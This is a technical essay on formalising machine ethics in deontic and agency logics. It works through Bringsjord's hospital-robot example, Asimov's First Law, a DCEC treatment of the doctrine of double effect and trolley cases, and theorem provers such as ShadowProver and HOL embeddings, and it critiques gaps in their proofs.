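R1 looks after patient H1, who is on life support and expected to recover. R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain that only a very expensive drug controls. R1 could end H1's life support without authorisation so that H1's organs could go to five people who will otherwise soon die. R2 could delay H2's drug to save money for a struggling hospital. In the formulas, "term" stands for ending H1's life support and "delay" for delaying H2's drug. ⊙R1(P) means "R1 ought to see to it that P", and ΔR1(P) means "R1 sees to it that P".

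There are four candidate codes, J, O, J⋆ and O⋆. (This O is the name of a code, not the operator.)

- J → ⊙R1(term)
- O → ⊙R2(¬delay)
- (J⋆ → J) ∧ (J⋆ → ⊙R2(delay))
- (O⋆ → O) ∧ (O⋆ → ⊙R1(¬term))

J is a harsh utilitarian code, and J⋆ extends it to the second robot. O is closer to common sense, and O⋆ extends it to the first robot. The paper prints the last two formulas without brackets. Under the usual conventions, O⋆ → O ∧ O⋆ → ⊙R1(¬term) would impose a duty on R1 only if O had been established separately, so the example would fail. The English glosses make the intended reading clear, although the gloss for J⋆ mistakenly assigns the delay to R1.

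Four more formulas connect what the robots do with a rating of the outcome.

| R1 sees to it that | R2 sees to it that | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| life support continues | relief comes on time | +!! (best) |
| life support continues | relief is delayed | − |
| life support ends | relief comes on time | −! |
| life support ends | relief is delayed | −!! (worst) |

The last premise is what the researchers call a natural and key assumption, that the robots meet all "stringent" obligations:

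⊙R1(⊙R1(P)) → ΔR1(P), and the same for R2.

They then assume each code in turn and check whether the best outcome follows. It follows only from O⋆. J makes R1 end life support, J⋆ does the same and also makes R2 delay the drug, and O leaves R1's conduct open. The researchers therefore describe this as a process that selects O⋆, though they hope human overseers would have required it anyway.

The process depends on a ranking that somebody typed in. The five people waiting for organs appear in the story but not in the formulas, and anyone who valued their lives above H1's could attach the plus signs to a different row. The formula for J does not mention consequences either, so the code is utilitarian only in its description. Dyoub and colleagues say that formalisations of this kind suit ethical systems built like law, with definite permissions and prohibitions, but not those that judge an act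 by its consequences.

### The missing step

Written out, the proof for O⋆ runs as follows.

1. O⋆ (supposition)
2. O (from 1 and the formula for O⋆)
3. ⊙R2(¬delay) (from 2 and the formula for O)
4. ⊙R1(¬term) (from 1 and the formula for O⋆)
5. ⊙R2(⊙R2(¬delay)) and ⊙R1(⊙R1(¬term)) (?)
6. ΔR2(¬delay) and ΔR1(¬term) (from 5 and the key assumption)
7. +!! (from 6 and the ratings)

Nothing in the printed example justifies line 5. The codes impose single obligations, but the key assumption applies only if a robot is obligated to see to it that it is obligated. Bringsjord and colleagues explain that being obligated to see to it that you are obligated to arrive at a meeting on time is more demanding than being obligated to arrive on time. They call the proofs easy "assuming that obligations are stringent", and leave the proof of stringency to human oversight and an interactive prover. They add that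 the formula has the same form as ◇□P → □P, a well-known theorem of modal logic meaning that whatever is possibly necessary is necessary.

That comparison doesn't justify line 5, which goes from one operator to two, because the theorem goes in the opposite direction. The theorem's counterpart for obligation would be that whatever is permitted to be obligatory is obligatory, and adding this to SDL still wouldn't make "Op implies OOp" provable.

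The step can be derived in Horty's logic without further assumptions. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) uses an equivalent version in which each agent has a set of ideal worlds instead of the values. ("Stit", from "sees to it that", is the usual name for this family of logics.) The set is never empty and consists of whole choices. Agent a ought to see to it that P if P is true throughout a's set. This condition doesn't depend on the world at which one evaluates the formula, so if it holds anywhere, it holds everywhere, including throughout a's ideal worlds. A single obligation therefore implies the doubled one. The converse also holds, because the set is not empty.

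This repairs the proof but makes the key assumption much stronger than it looked. If every obligation is stringent, the assumption amounts to ⊙R1(P) → ΔR1(P), meaning that R1 does whatever it ought to do. The logic doesn't require this. Lyon and van Berkel give the example of Jade, a cyclist in London who ought to ride on the left, could do so, and chooses not to. Their formula for her case is consistent, but the key assumption would make it a contradiction. So the example shows that O⋆ leads to the best outcome if the robots obey it. If R1 ended life support under O⋆, perhaps because of a fault, the premises would contradict the facts, and a prover could derive anything from the two together.

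### Handing the problem to an ordinary prover

The group implemented the logic in Athena, an interactive prover. For readers without it, they describe a way to check the example with any first-order prover. The operators and connectives become function symbols, so that a whole sentence of the deontic logic becomes a term, the kind of expression that normally names an individual. A predicate T marks the sentences that are theorems. R1's duty under O⋆ then looks like this:

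O-star → T(o(r1, n(term)))

Here n stands for "not" and o for "ought to see to it that". The rest has to follow the same pattern. With s for "sees to it that", the key assumption, the missing step and the best outcome could be written like this:

- ∀a ∀x (T(o(a, o(a, x))) → T(s(a, x)))
- ∀a ∀x (T(o(a, x)) → T(o(a, o(a, x))))
- (T(s(r1, n(term))) ∧ T(s(r2, n(delay)))) → T(best)

The variable x ranges over sentences, so one line covers every possible duty. The method encodes the rules of proof and leaves out possible worlds and values. It lets the user run fast provers that other people maintain, which Bringsjord and colleagues consider essential.

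The predicate T is meant to mark theorems, but in the example it also has to mark whatever follows from the supposed code. If a programmer adds the necessitation rule in the form "if T(x), then T(o(a, x))", the missing step follows as an instance of the rule. But the rule also applies to any plain fact entered with T, such as "H2 is in pain", so the programmer has to mark theorems and facts differently, as in SDL.

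### The same ward in SDL

Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2015), in *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics*, returned to the example but dropped the logic of agency, citing Murakami for the claim that this logic differs little from SDL. Their □ is SDL's "it ought to be that", and R1's duty under O⋆ becomes □¬act(ag1, term). The prover treats act(ag1, term) as a single letter, although the expression appears to mention an agent and an action. Furbach and Schon (2014), in *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning*, make the same point about similar expressions when they discuss a psychological experiment with cards.

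The researchers translated the problem into a description logic and gave it to Hyper, a first-order prover. Description logics, most of which are decidable, are languages for defining classes of things by their relations to other things. Here the things are worlds, and a relation r links each world to its ideal alternatives. "It ought to be that P" becomes the class of worlds whose r-alternatives are all P-worlds, and axiom D becomes the requirement that every world has at least one r-alternative. The ratings also have to hold in the ideal worlds, so the researchers put a □ in front of each rating. To test O⋆, they asked whether the premises and O⋆ can be true together with "it is permitted that the best outcome does not come about". Hyper took 2.596 seconds to show that they cannot, and Pellet, a program built for description logics, took 2.548 seconds.

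This version doesn't need to assume that the robots obey, because it proves less. Furbach and colleagues describe the query as a test of whether the best outcome "will come to pass" under O⋆, but the provers showed that it comes about in every ideal world, which means that it ought to come about. The 2006 version reaches a conclusion about what actually happens, but only by assuming that the robots do as they ought.

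The two versions also differ in that SDL requires R1 only to refrain from ending H1's life support, while the logic of agency requires R1 to see to it that life support does not end, whoever might end it. Lyon and van Berkel derive "ought implies can" as a theorem of that logic: if R1 ought to see to it that P, some choice open to R1 guarantees P. If R2 can also reach the switch, R2 has a choice that guarantees the end of life support. By independence of agents, that choice must be compatible with anything R1 does, so R1 has no choice that guarantees that life support continues. So R1 has no duty to see to it that life support continues, which contradicts O⋆. The 2006 formulas are therefore consistent only if R2 can't switch off H1's life support, which the premises don't state. One could avoid the contradiction by naming the act "R1 ends life support" and obliging R1 to see to it that this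 does not happen.

### Asimov's First Law

The hospital formulas contain no quantifiers, so each robot and each act needs a line of its own. Isaac Asimov's First Law, from his fiction of the 1940s, forbids any robot to harm any human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. No list of such lines could cover it. Bringsjord and colleagues give this as the sort of formula it requires:

∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙x(¬p)))

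The formula means that if x is a robot, y is a human and the state of affairs p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not obtain. The quantifiers over x and y are first-order, but the quantifier over p is different, because p is an argument of a predicate in Injurious(p, y) and a sentence in ⊙x(¬p). Neither MADL nor first-order modal logic allows p to be both. Expressing the formula requires either a logic that quantifies over propositions or the encoding with T, in which sentences are already terms and ⊙x(¬p) becomes T(o(x, n(p))).

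The formula covers inaction as well as action, since a robot that lets p happen has not seen to it that p doesn't happen. Under Horty's semantics, though, it is too strong. If any other agent can injure a human, no robot can guarantee that the injury won't happen, so the law is false by the principle that "ought implies can". The law also leads to a contradiction if a surgeon can only amputate a gangrenous leg or leave it, and both count as injurious. Asimov's other two laws also need some way to handle exceptions, since they contain the words "except" and "as long as".

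### Proof, testing and the limits of the method

The researchers' main argument for this formal machinery is that a proof can establish trust in software, while generalising from successful tests (enumerative induction) cannot. Bringsjord's *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!* (2006), the slides for a talk the same year, states that "Enumerative induction will get us killed" and calls logic "our only hope". The paper is more cautious and allows that an approach without logic might work, though the researchers knew of none.

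They are right that testing is weak, but their own example shows that proof does not replace it. Lines 1 to 5 of the proof concern what the robots ought to do, and logic can establish them from the code. Line 6 concerns what the robots actually do, so to justify it somebody has to verify the control software and then test whether the sensors recognise the right patient and the pump delivers the right dose. The proof shows which claims need testing, which is still a considerable advantage over testing the robot as a whole.

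Bringsjord and colleagues concede three limits. The first is that their method makes no provision for human wrongdoing, a problem they illustrate with Chisholm's paradox. Given the key assumption, a robot's own failure would be just as damaging.

Speed is another difficulty. They accept that proofs in the expressive logics they have in mind will take time, but reply that a code, its axioms and the facts of one domain would together come to no more than four million formulas, and that programs could already reason over sets of that size fast enough. But speed doesn't depend only on the number of formulas. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) studies the logic of agency without "ought" and without time. For one agent, deciding whether a formula in this logic can be true is about as hard as it is in propositional logic. For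 two or more agents, the worst cases take time that grows exponentially with the length of the formula, whatever the procedure. Suspending the robot while humans work on a hard case would not solve the problem on this ward, because O forbids delaying H2's drug, and a robot that stops to ask whether it may give the drug is delaying it.

They also admit that the method is useless where nobody can state a code. They advise engineers not to build robots for life-or-death situations if ethicists and computer scientists can't express the governing principles in clear English or another natural language. The rule is sensible, but people can still formalise a clear sentence badly, as the First Law shows.

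### What became of the programme

According to Lyon and van Berkel, the Athena implementation had no search procedure that was sure to stop, did not construct explicit proofs by itself, and could not explain why a search had failed. Their 2024 algorithm fixes all three problems for Horty's logic. It accepts any formula and returns either a proof or a countermodel, a situation in which the formula is false. They use it to work out an agent's duties from a set of facts and norms, to check whether a planned choice complies with them, and to check whether an agent can still fulfil all its duties together. They do not claim that it suits decisions a machine has to make quickly.

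Other logicians have extended the language. The hospital example includes an act called "delay", but its logic cannot represent time. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) added time and removed the commitment to utilitarian values. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) has an operator for "until", a complete set of axioms and a proof of decidability. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) added beliefs and expected utility, which would help R1 with its morphine decision. If R1 believes that the nurse gives a dose one time in ten, the full dose has an expected value of 9 and the half dose 5.1, so R1 has a reason to choose the full dose, which dominance could not provide.

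Bringsjord's group moved to a richer calculus that also covers what agents know and believe. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* places this calculus in a stack of increasingly expressive systems, below a version that adds conditional logic. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (2021), Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola considered an agent that has to solve an ethical problem using possibly inconsistent reports from other agents. The 2006 method could not have handled inconsistent reports, because in its logic anything follows from a contradiction.

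## The doctrine of double effect

Bringsjord's group used its richer calculus, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC), to formalise the doctrine of double effect, a principle about actions that do both good and harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits Thomas Aquinas with introducing the principle. He argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's 1949 version permits such an action under four conditions. The action must be good or indifferent in itself, the agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one, the bad effect must not produce the good one, and there must be a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

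In a stock example, a doctor may give a dying patient a large dose of morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it will hasten death, but may not give the same dose in order to hasten death. (According to the encyclopedia, it is a mistake to assume that opioid pain relief tends to hasten death.) The drug, dose and outcome are the same in both cases, so a formula that describes only actions and outcomes cannot distinguish them.

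### What each clause requires

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a version with five clauses:

- C1: the action is not forbidden;
- C2: the good it does exceeds the harm by more than a set amount, γ;
- C3: the agent intends only the good effects and none of the bad ones;
- C4: the bad effects are not a means to the good ones;
- C5: if there are bad effects, the agent would rather the situation were different, so that it did not have to act.

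*On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes an extension that covers self-sacrifice. The agent must believe, when it acts, that C1 and C2 hold. C4 gains an exception that allows harm as a means if the agent knows that it alone will suffer the harm.

| Clause | What the language needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | operators for obligation and belief | the agent has to believe that no prohibition applies |
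| C2 | quantifiers and arithmetic | someone has to add up the values of all the effects and compare the total with γ |
| C3 | an intention operator with a time index | only what the agent intends at the time of the action counts |
| C4 | axioms about causes and effects, and knowledge about oneself | a means is a kind of cause, and the exception covers only harm to the agent |
| C5 | counterfactuals | the clause concerns what the agent would prefer if things were otherwise |

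An agent can know something about a person without knowing that it is that person. A robot might read that unit R7 will be crushed without knowing that it is R7. It then knows that R7 will be harmed, but it is not knowingly sacrificing itself. Philosophers call first-person attitudes, such as knowing that "I will be crushed", *de se*. An input file for the group's prover, which Govindarajulu published under the name naveensundarg (2017), represents them with a function called "self". In the file, an agent drops itself in front of a trolley, and the prover has to show that the agent knows this will harm only itself. But one premise is that the agent knows everyone is identical to their "self". This removes the distinction between knowing about R7 and knowing about oneself, so the file cannot represent R7's confusion.

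### Events, effects and time

DCEC is a mixed language. Its base is a classical first-order theory, the event calculus, whose axioms determine what is true at which time. A state that can change is called a fluent, and events initiate or terminate fluents. A fluent that an event has initiated goes on holding until another event terminates it. In a simple version:

∀e ∀f ∀t₁ ∀t₂ ((happens(e, t₁) ∧ initiates(e, f, t₁) ∧ t₁ < t₂ ∧ ¬clipped(t₁, f, t₂)) → Holds(f, t₂))

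∀f ∀t₁ ∀t₂ (clipped(t₁, f, t₂) ↔ ∃e ∃t (happens(e, t) ∧ t₁ < t ∧ t < t₂ ∧ terminates(e, f, t)))

Similar axioms cover fluents that hold from the start and fluents that have stopped holding. Suppose a nurse starts a morphine pump at time 2 and stops it at time 6. Under the domain axioms, starting the pump initiates the fluent "the pump is running" and stopping it terminates that fluent. At time 4 the pump is running, because the nurse has started it and nothing has stopped it since. At time 8 the first axiom no longer applies, because the fluent was clipped when the nurse stopped the pump. Without such axioms, an author would have to specify that the pump keeps running when the nurse opens a window, answers the telephone or does anything else unrelated to the pump.

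The reasoner shows that nothing stopped the pump between times 2 and 4 by assuming that the recorded events are the only ones. If somebody adds a power cut at time 3, the conclusion about time 4 no longer follows. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that this makes provability in their system non-monotonic. For predictions about the world, the group therefore gave up the lasting proofs it had wanted in 2006.

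### Belief, intention and duty

The modal operators build on this theory, and most of them take an agent, a time and a formula. K(a, t, φ) means that agent a knows at time t that φ, and B, I and D work likewise for belief, intention and desire. The duty operator, O, is dyadic to avoid the contradictions of SDL. O(a, t, φ, χ) means that if φ holds, a ought at t to see to it that χ.

DCEC's designers define each operator by its rules of inference and reject possible worlds. Under these rules, an agent knows whatever it perceives, believes whatever it knows, and knows only what is true. It also knows everything that follows from what it knows, and believes everything that follows from what it believes. The designers think this idealisation suits organisations better than ordinary humans.

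Under one rule, an agent a intends χ if it has a duty to see to it that χ in circumstances φ, believes it has this duty, and believes the circumstances obtain. This rule supplies the step from a conditional duty and the facts to an instruction, which someone had to program in system E. It is also safer than the hospital example's assumption that robots do what they ought, because a robot can intend to do its duty and fail without contradicting any premise.

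### The trolley, clause by clause

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested the formalisation on two trolley problems from a set of 19 that psychologists had put to human subjects. In both, a runaway trolley on track 1 is heading for P1 at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the first scenario, the agent can switch the trolley at position 3 onto track 2, where it will kill P3. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push P3 onto track 1 at position 3, which will stop the trolley and kill P3.

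The background axioms, Γ, describe the tracks, the people and the trolley's movement. Under one axiom, a trolley that has been on a track for Δ moments is at position Δ. Another gives the agent a duty to save P1 and P2. The researchers would rather have derived this duty from deeper principles, but the human subjects also received it as an instruction. The printed grammar of DCEC allows only duties to perform or omit an action, so it would have to be loosened to express a duty that nobody be dead.

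Being dead has the value −1 at each moment, every other fluent has the value 0, and γ is 0.5. The switch passes the four formalised clauses as follows. (Where the paper's formulas and its English explanations disagree, this account follows the English.)

**C1.** Γ does not prove that the agent ought to refrain, that is, Γ ⊬ O(a, now, σ, ¬happens(action(a, switch), now)), where σ describes the situation.

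**C2.** For each moment y after the action, up to a horizon H, the program adds the values μ of the fluents that the action initiates and subtracts the values of those that it terminates. The total has to exceed γ:

Σ (from y = t + 1 to H) [Σ μ(f, y) over initiated f − Σ μ(f, y) over terminated f] > γ

Once the trolley has passed everyone, each moment contributes −1 for P3 and +2 for P1 and P2, for a total of +1. This requires a generous reading of "initiates" and "terminates". Throwing the switch directly changes only which track the trolley is on, and that has no value in itself. It also cannot terminate the deaths of P1 and P2, who are still alive. The deaths have to enter the calculation through a comparison with what happens if nobody acts, and the researchers did simulate both courses of events.

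**C3.** The formal version requires that the agent intend at least one good effect and no bad effects. Because of its duty, the agent intends that P1 and P2 never be dead, so it intends, for instance, that P1 not be dead at time 5. Nothing in Γ implies that the agent intends P3 to die.

**C4.** The researchers define a new operator, ▷, for "is a means to". To test whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes from Γ every formula that mentions an entity involved in the first effect, then checks whether the second still occurs. When the formulas that mention P3 are deleted, the switched trolley still misses P1 and P2, so P3's death is only a side effect.

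The push passes C1 and C3 as well, but it fails C4. Without P3 there is nobody to push, the trolley keeps going, and P1 and P2 die.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking C4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | permitted | not permitted |

Checking C1 and C3 took another 0.57 seconds for both scenarios together, for a total of about 4.2 seconds. The verdicts match many people's judgements. The times show little about larger problems, since each scenario has fewer than 40 formulas, far from the millions the group allowed for in 2006. The model also treats every effect as certain. *Strength Factors*, a companion paper from the same year, proposes an uncertainty system for this kind of logic.

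Only C4 separates the two scenarios, so the intention operator did not contribute to the difference in verdicts. The agent's only stated intention comes from its duty to save P1 and P2, and no listed rule makes an agent intend the means it chooses. This matters for Frances Kamm's proposed doctrine of triple effect, which allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord regard her doctrine as covered by their formalisation, but if they dropped C4 and kept the same premises, the push would become permissible.

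The paper lists no rule for deriving intentions from other intentions, but the prover needs one because the published input file requires it to derive "the agent intends that P1 not be dead at time 5" from "the agent intends that P1 and P2 never be dead". The verdicts depend on how broad that rule is. If it implied that agents intend whatever their intended actions cause, they would intend every side effect, and the doctrine would lose its point. The file also contains an error that a prover would not detect. In its first problem, the duty to save P1 and P2 names P1 twice and omits P2.

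### Removing the person or removing the harm

The definition of "means" answers an objection to the doctrine known as the problem of closeness. Someone who pushes P3 can claim to have intended only that a heavy body stop the trolley, with the death as a regrettable side effect. This excuse fails because the program deletes P3 altogether, including the body. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed something similar, a version of the doctrine that counts against harming people by deliberately involving them in one's plan.

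The same feature explains why self-sacrifice needs an exception. When a soldier throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, defenders of the doctrine usually say that he merely foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan objects that if somebody else had shoved him onto the grenade, we would call the harm an intended means, and that we should call it the same when he jumps. The deletion test gives the result Kagan argues for, because without the soldier the comrades die. The 2017 clauses therefore forbid the sacrifice, and the 2019 version has to permit it separately.

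The test goes wrong when the harm and the benefit involve the same person. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that it is less intuitive when two events share an object, as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks. This is the normal case in medicine. If a robot gives morphine to patient 12, the drug relieves the patient's pain and slows the patient's breathing. Deleting everything about patient 12 also deletes the relief, so the test counts the slower breathing as a means to the relief, and C4 forbids giving the morphine, which is the standard example of an act the doctrine permits. Deleting only the harm would fix this, but then pushing P3 would pass the test, because deleting only his death would leave his body on the track, where it would still stop the trolley.

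The other gap is C5, which requires the action to be unavoidable. The researchers left it for future work because counterfactual reasoning is computationally hard, and they say earlier rigorous treatments had not discussed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, plausible versions of the doctrine require agents to minimise harm and look for less harmful alternatives. None of the formalised clauses requires this. If there were a third, empty track, switching the trolley onto P3's track would still satisfy C1 to C4, and only C5 could rule it out.

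### Machines that do not reason in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to apply the doctrine to systems built by other methods, including neural networks. In their example, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a dog or a human, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine. To check compliance, it is therefore not enough to know a system's actions and utilities. A checker also needs to know what the system intends and what it is forbidden to do. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that they cannot verify a black box, and that asking it for its intentions means trusting its answer.

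They sketch how to get the information from a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a stated goal. The goal serves as the intention. An effect counts as a means to another if one action in the plan requires the first effect and a later action produces the second. This definition is too broad. If a hospital robot records one patient's death and then relieves another patient's pain, the death counts as a means to the relief, because recording a death requires that somebody has died.

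### Why "believes" cannot be an ordinary predicate

DCEC needs a prover that can handle its operators, and the easiest way to get one would be to treat them as predicates of first-order logic. In first-order logic, if two names refer to the same thing, either can replace the other anywhere. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show the result with a murder case, in which agent a knows that the owner of the knife is the killer but does not know that Moe owns it:

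1. K(a, Killer(owner(knife))) (premise)
2. ¬K(a, Killer(Moe)) (premise)
3. Moe = owner(knife) (premise)
4. K(a, Killer(Moe)) (from 1 and 3, by substitution), which contradicts line 2

All three premises can be true together, so the error is in the translation. With intentions, this error can also produce a wrong moral verdict. Suppose a robot intends to switch off the machine at socket 3, not knowing that the machine is patient 12's ventilator. In the translation, it follows by substitution that the robot intends to switch off patient 12's ventilator, so the robot is condemned under C3 for something it did not intend.

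The group, based at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab, writes in *The Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus DCEC* that turning beliefs into fluents of the event calculus fails for the same reason, and that more complicated first-order encodings all seem to fail too. The encoding with T from the hospital example would have this problem as soon as its terms included descriptions such as "the owner of the knife". Classical logic is not ruled out, though, because an embedding in HOL can make the owner of the knife depend on the possible world. An identity in the actual world then does not carry over to the worlds that agent a considers possible.

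Another approach is to write DCEC's entire proof system as first-order axioms and use the first-order prover as a kind of programming language. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call this accurate but "excruciatingly slow".

### Hiding modal formulas from the prover

Their own program, ShadowProver, combines an ordinary first-order prover called SNARK with separate rules for the modal operators. Govindarajulu and colleagues describe the algorithm for a small calculus with belief, obligation and goals, and the RAIR Lab gives a similar outline:

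1. Replace each modal formula with an atomic symbol of its own, its "shadow".
2. Give the result to the first-order prover. If it finds a proof, stop.
3. Otherwise apply the modal rules to the original premises, reason in the same way inside each agent's beliefs, and add the results to the premises.
4. If this adds nothing new, report failure. Otherwise go back to step 1.

In the murder case, line 1 becomes the symbol A₁ and line 2 becomes ¬A₂. The identity in line 3 cannot change anything inside A₁, so the contradiction does not arise. If a instead finds out who owns the knife, K(a, Moe = owner(knife)), with the shadow A₃, replaces line 2. The goal is then to prove K(a, Killer(Moe)), which has the shadow A₂.

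In the first round, the prover cannot derive A₂ from A₁, A₃ and the identity. The program then derives Killer(Moe) from the two things a knows, Killer(owner(knife)) and Moe = owner(knife). It adds K(a, Killer(Moe)) to the premises, and the second round succeeds. The program still substitutes terms, but only with identities that a knows.

Like the encoding with T, the method leaves most of the search to an existing prover. SNARK also has procedures for the simple arithmetic that C2 needs. Users can add rules for new operators without constructing a semantics for them, but then they can't use a model finder to show that the premises are consistent.

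The published sketch also assumes a first-order prover that returns either a proof or "fail". Since first-order logic is undecidable, SNARK needs a time limit in practice, and it will miss any proof that takes longer. The outer loop may not end either, since some rules of the full calculus can produce new formulas indefinitely. For example, if something is common knowledge, then a knows it, b knows that a knows it, and so on.

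Quantifiers make it unclear whether the program is sound, that is, whether everything it proves follows from its premises. For example, "there is a patient whom the robot believes to be allergic" is written ∃x B(r, t, Allergic(x)). If the program replaces the belief formula with A, this becomes ∃x A. Since x no longer occurs in A, that is equivalent to ∀x A, so the prover could conclude that the robot believes every patient to be allergic. Replacing the whole sentence, quantifier included, avoids this mistake, but then the first-order prover cannot infer that the robot believes patient 12 to be allergic from "the robot believes of every patient that he is allergic". The software may have a solution, but the published outlines do not give one. The formal version of C3 also has a quantifier, "there is a good effect", outside the intention operator. The input file avoids the problem by limiting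 each query to one person and one time.

### Permission by failure to prove

Completeness, the guarantee that the prover finds every proof that exists, is a safety property here because C1 requires that Γ not prove a prohibition and C3 that Γ not prove a bad intention. If the prover misses a proof of a prohibition, the forbidden action passes C1 and can be permitted, whereas in the 2006 method an undecided question stopped the robot. A careful implementation would treat a timeout as undecided and hand the case to a human, but an incomplete prover may also stop and report failure when a proof exists.

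In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues left proofs of soundness and completeness to future work. They also said there was no similar DCEC reasoner to compare with theirs, and planned to isolate fragments of the calculus that would allow benchmarks against other provers. However, the RAIR Lab's page lists a second prover, TALOS, which uses a different first-order prover and handles a closely related version of the calculus.

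Neither the proofs nor the benchmarks seem to have appeared since. The RAIR Lab's publication list, which runs to early 2023, has later titles on uncertainty and on explaining modal proofs in natural language, but none on the soundness, completeness or comparative speed of the lab's software, *ShadowProver*. According to its instructions, the software is fast "without sacrificing consistency", but they do not mention completeness. The instructions also note that the program, which requires Java 8, has been known not to work on newer versions.

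Bringsjord and colleagues have kept using ShadowProver. In their 2021 paper on conflicting reports, it is the reasoner in a four-step plan for building a moral machine. The plan is meant to end with a robot that people can formally verify "to always act in accordance with an ethical theory". This verification would depend on the prover, so the missing results matter more to this plan than to the trolley experiments.

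A comparison would be feasible for at least part of the calculus. *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems* (2022) compares provers built for first-order modal logic with classical provers run on translations of the same problems. It also uses disagreements between provers to detect translation errors. The same check on a fragment of DCEC could reveal incorrect or missed proofs, although agreement between provers would not rule out either kind of error.

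## Modal logic translated into higher-order logic

A classical prover can work on a modal problem once the modal operators are removed, usually by writing out their truth conditions. The result is an ordinary formula about possible worlds. The hospital encoding with T instead stated rules of proof, without mentioning worlds.

### The standard translation

This method, called the standard translation, starts with a modal formula and a variable x for the world at which the formula is evaluated. A letter p becomes p(x), meaning that p is true at x, and connectives such as ¬ and → do not change. Oφ becomes "for every world y, if R(x, y), then φ is true at y", where R(x, y) means "y is acceptable from x".

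Take the rule that it ought to be that if the robot gives morphine (m), it ought to record the dose (d). In SDL this is O(m → Od). The translation works from the outside in, with square brackets around the parts still to be done:

1. ∀y (R(x, y) → [m → Od at y])
2. ∀y (R(x, y) → (m(y) → [Od at y]))
3. ∀y (R(x, y) → (m(y) → ∀z (R(y, z) → d(z))))

SDL also needs the premise that R is serial, ∀x ∃y R(x, y). A formula is valid in SDL exactly when its translation, with ∀x in front, follows from that premise. Anderson's ∀w (¬p(w) → V(w)) was already a translation of this kind, simplified because the same worlds are acceptable from every world.

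### Which first-order formulas are modal

Every modal formula has a first-order translation, but many first-order formulas about worlds translate nothing modal. Johan van Benthem proved in the 1970s exactly where the line runs. His theorem uses the idea of a bisimulation, a way of linking worlds in one model to worlds in another so that two conditions hold:

- linked worlds make the same letters true;
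- if x and x′ are linked and y is acceptable from x, then some world linked to y is acceptable from x′, and the same holds in the other direction.

According to the theorem, a first-order formula about one world x is equivalent to the translation of a modal formula exactly when it has the same truth value at any two linked worlds.

No modal formula is equivalent to R(x, x), which means that world x is acceptable by its own standards. Suppose one model contains a single world c that is acceptable from itself, and another contains worlds a and b, each acceptable only from the other, with the same letters true at all three worlds. Linking c to both a and b gives a bisimulation, so every modal formula has the same truth value at c and at a. But R(x, x) is true at c and false at a. If R(x, x) holds at the actual world, nobody there is breaking any duty. SDL can express that a particular duty is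 fulfilled (Op → p), but not that all duties are. It also can't express that exactly one world is acceptable, because adding a duplicate of that world changes no modal formula's truth value.

The theorem shows that a modal language can express every first-order condition on a world except those that distinguish between linked worlds, so the gap is narrow in this respect. But the theorem covers only formulas about worlds, the relation R and the letters true at each world. The classical pain-relief axioms also quantify over robots, patients and times, and a propositional modal logic has no names or variables for these.

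### Building the logic inside HOL

HOL lets users keep the modal notation and still use a classical prover. The method, called a shallow embedding, defines each modal operator as an abbreviation for its truth condition. In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (2018), Benzmüller and Parent proposed it as the basis for a workbench with several deontic logics, and it became the core of LogiKEy.

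The translation first introduces a type for worlds. A proposition is then a function from worlds to truth values, or equivalently the set of worlds where it is true. The notation λw. … stands for the function that takes a world w and returns whatever follows the dot. The constant R denotes the accessibility relation, and aw denotes the actual world.

| Modal notation | Definition in HOL | In words |
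|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | λw. ¬φ(w) | the worlds where φ is false |
| φ → ψ | λw. (φ(w) → ψ(w)) | the worlds where φ is false or ψ is true |
| Oφ | λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → φ(v)) | the worlds from which only φ-worlds are acceptable |
| ∀x φ(x) | λw. ∀x φ(x)(w) | the worlds where φ holds of every x |
| φ is valid | ∀w φ(w) | φ is true at all worlds |
| φ is actually true | φ(aw) | φ is true at the actual world |

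To check whether O(m → Od) is valid, the prover unfolds the definitions, which produces the standard translation without a separate translation program. Axiom K and necessitation become theorems about the defined operator. Benzmüller and colleagues add seriality as an axiom to get SDL, and D then follows.

The fourth row uses HOL's own quantifier, applied at each world, so x can have any type. If x ranges over patients, the result is a first-order modal logic. If x ranges over propositions, the formula for Asimov's First Law is legal as written, even though p has to be both an argument and a sentence. However, this translation treats two sentences that are true at the same worlds as the same proposition, so if giving morphine and slowing the patient's breathing occur at exactly the same worlds, either both are injurious or neither is.

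This quantifier also ranges over the same individuals at every world. If each drug ought to be locked away, then it ought to be the case that every drug is locked away, since the ideal worlds cannot contain a drug that the actual world lacks. Logicians call this the Barcan formula. An author who does not want this inference can define a second quantifier that covers only the individuals that exist at the world being evaluated.

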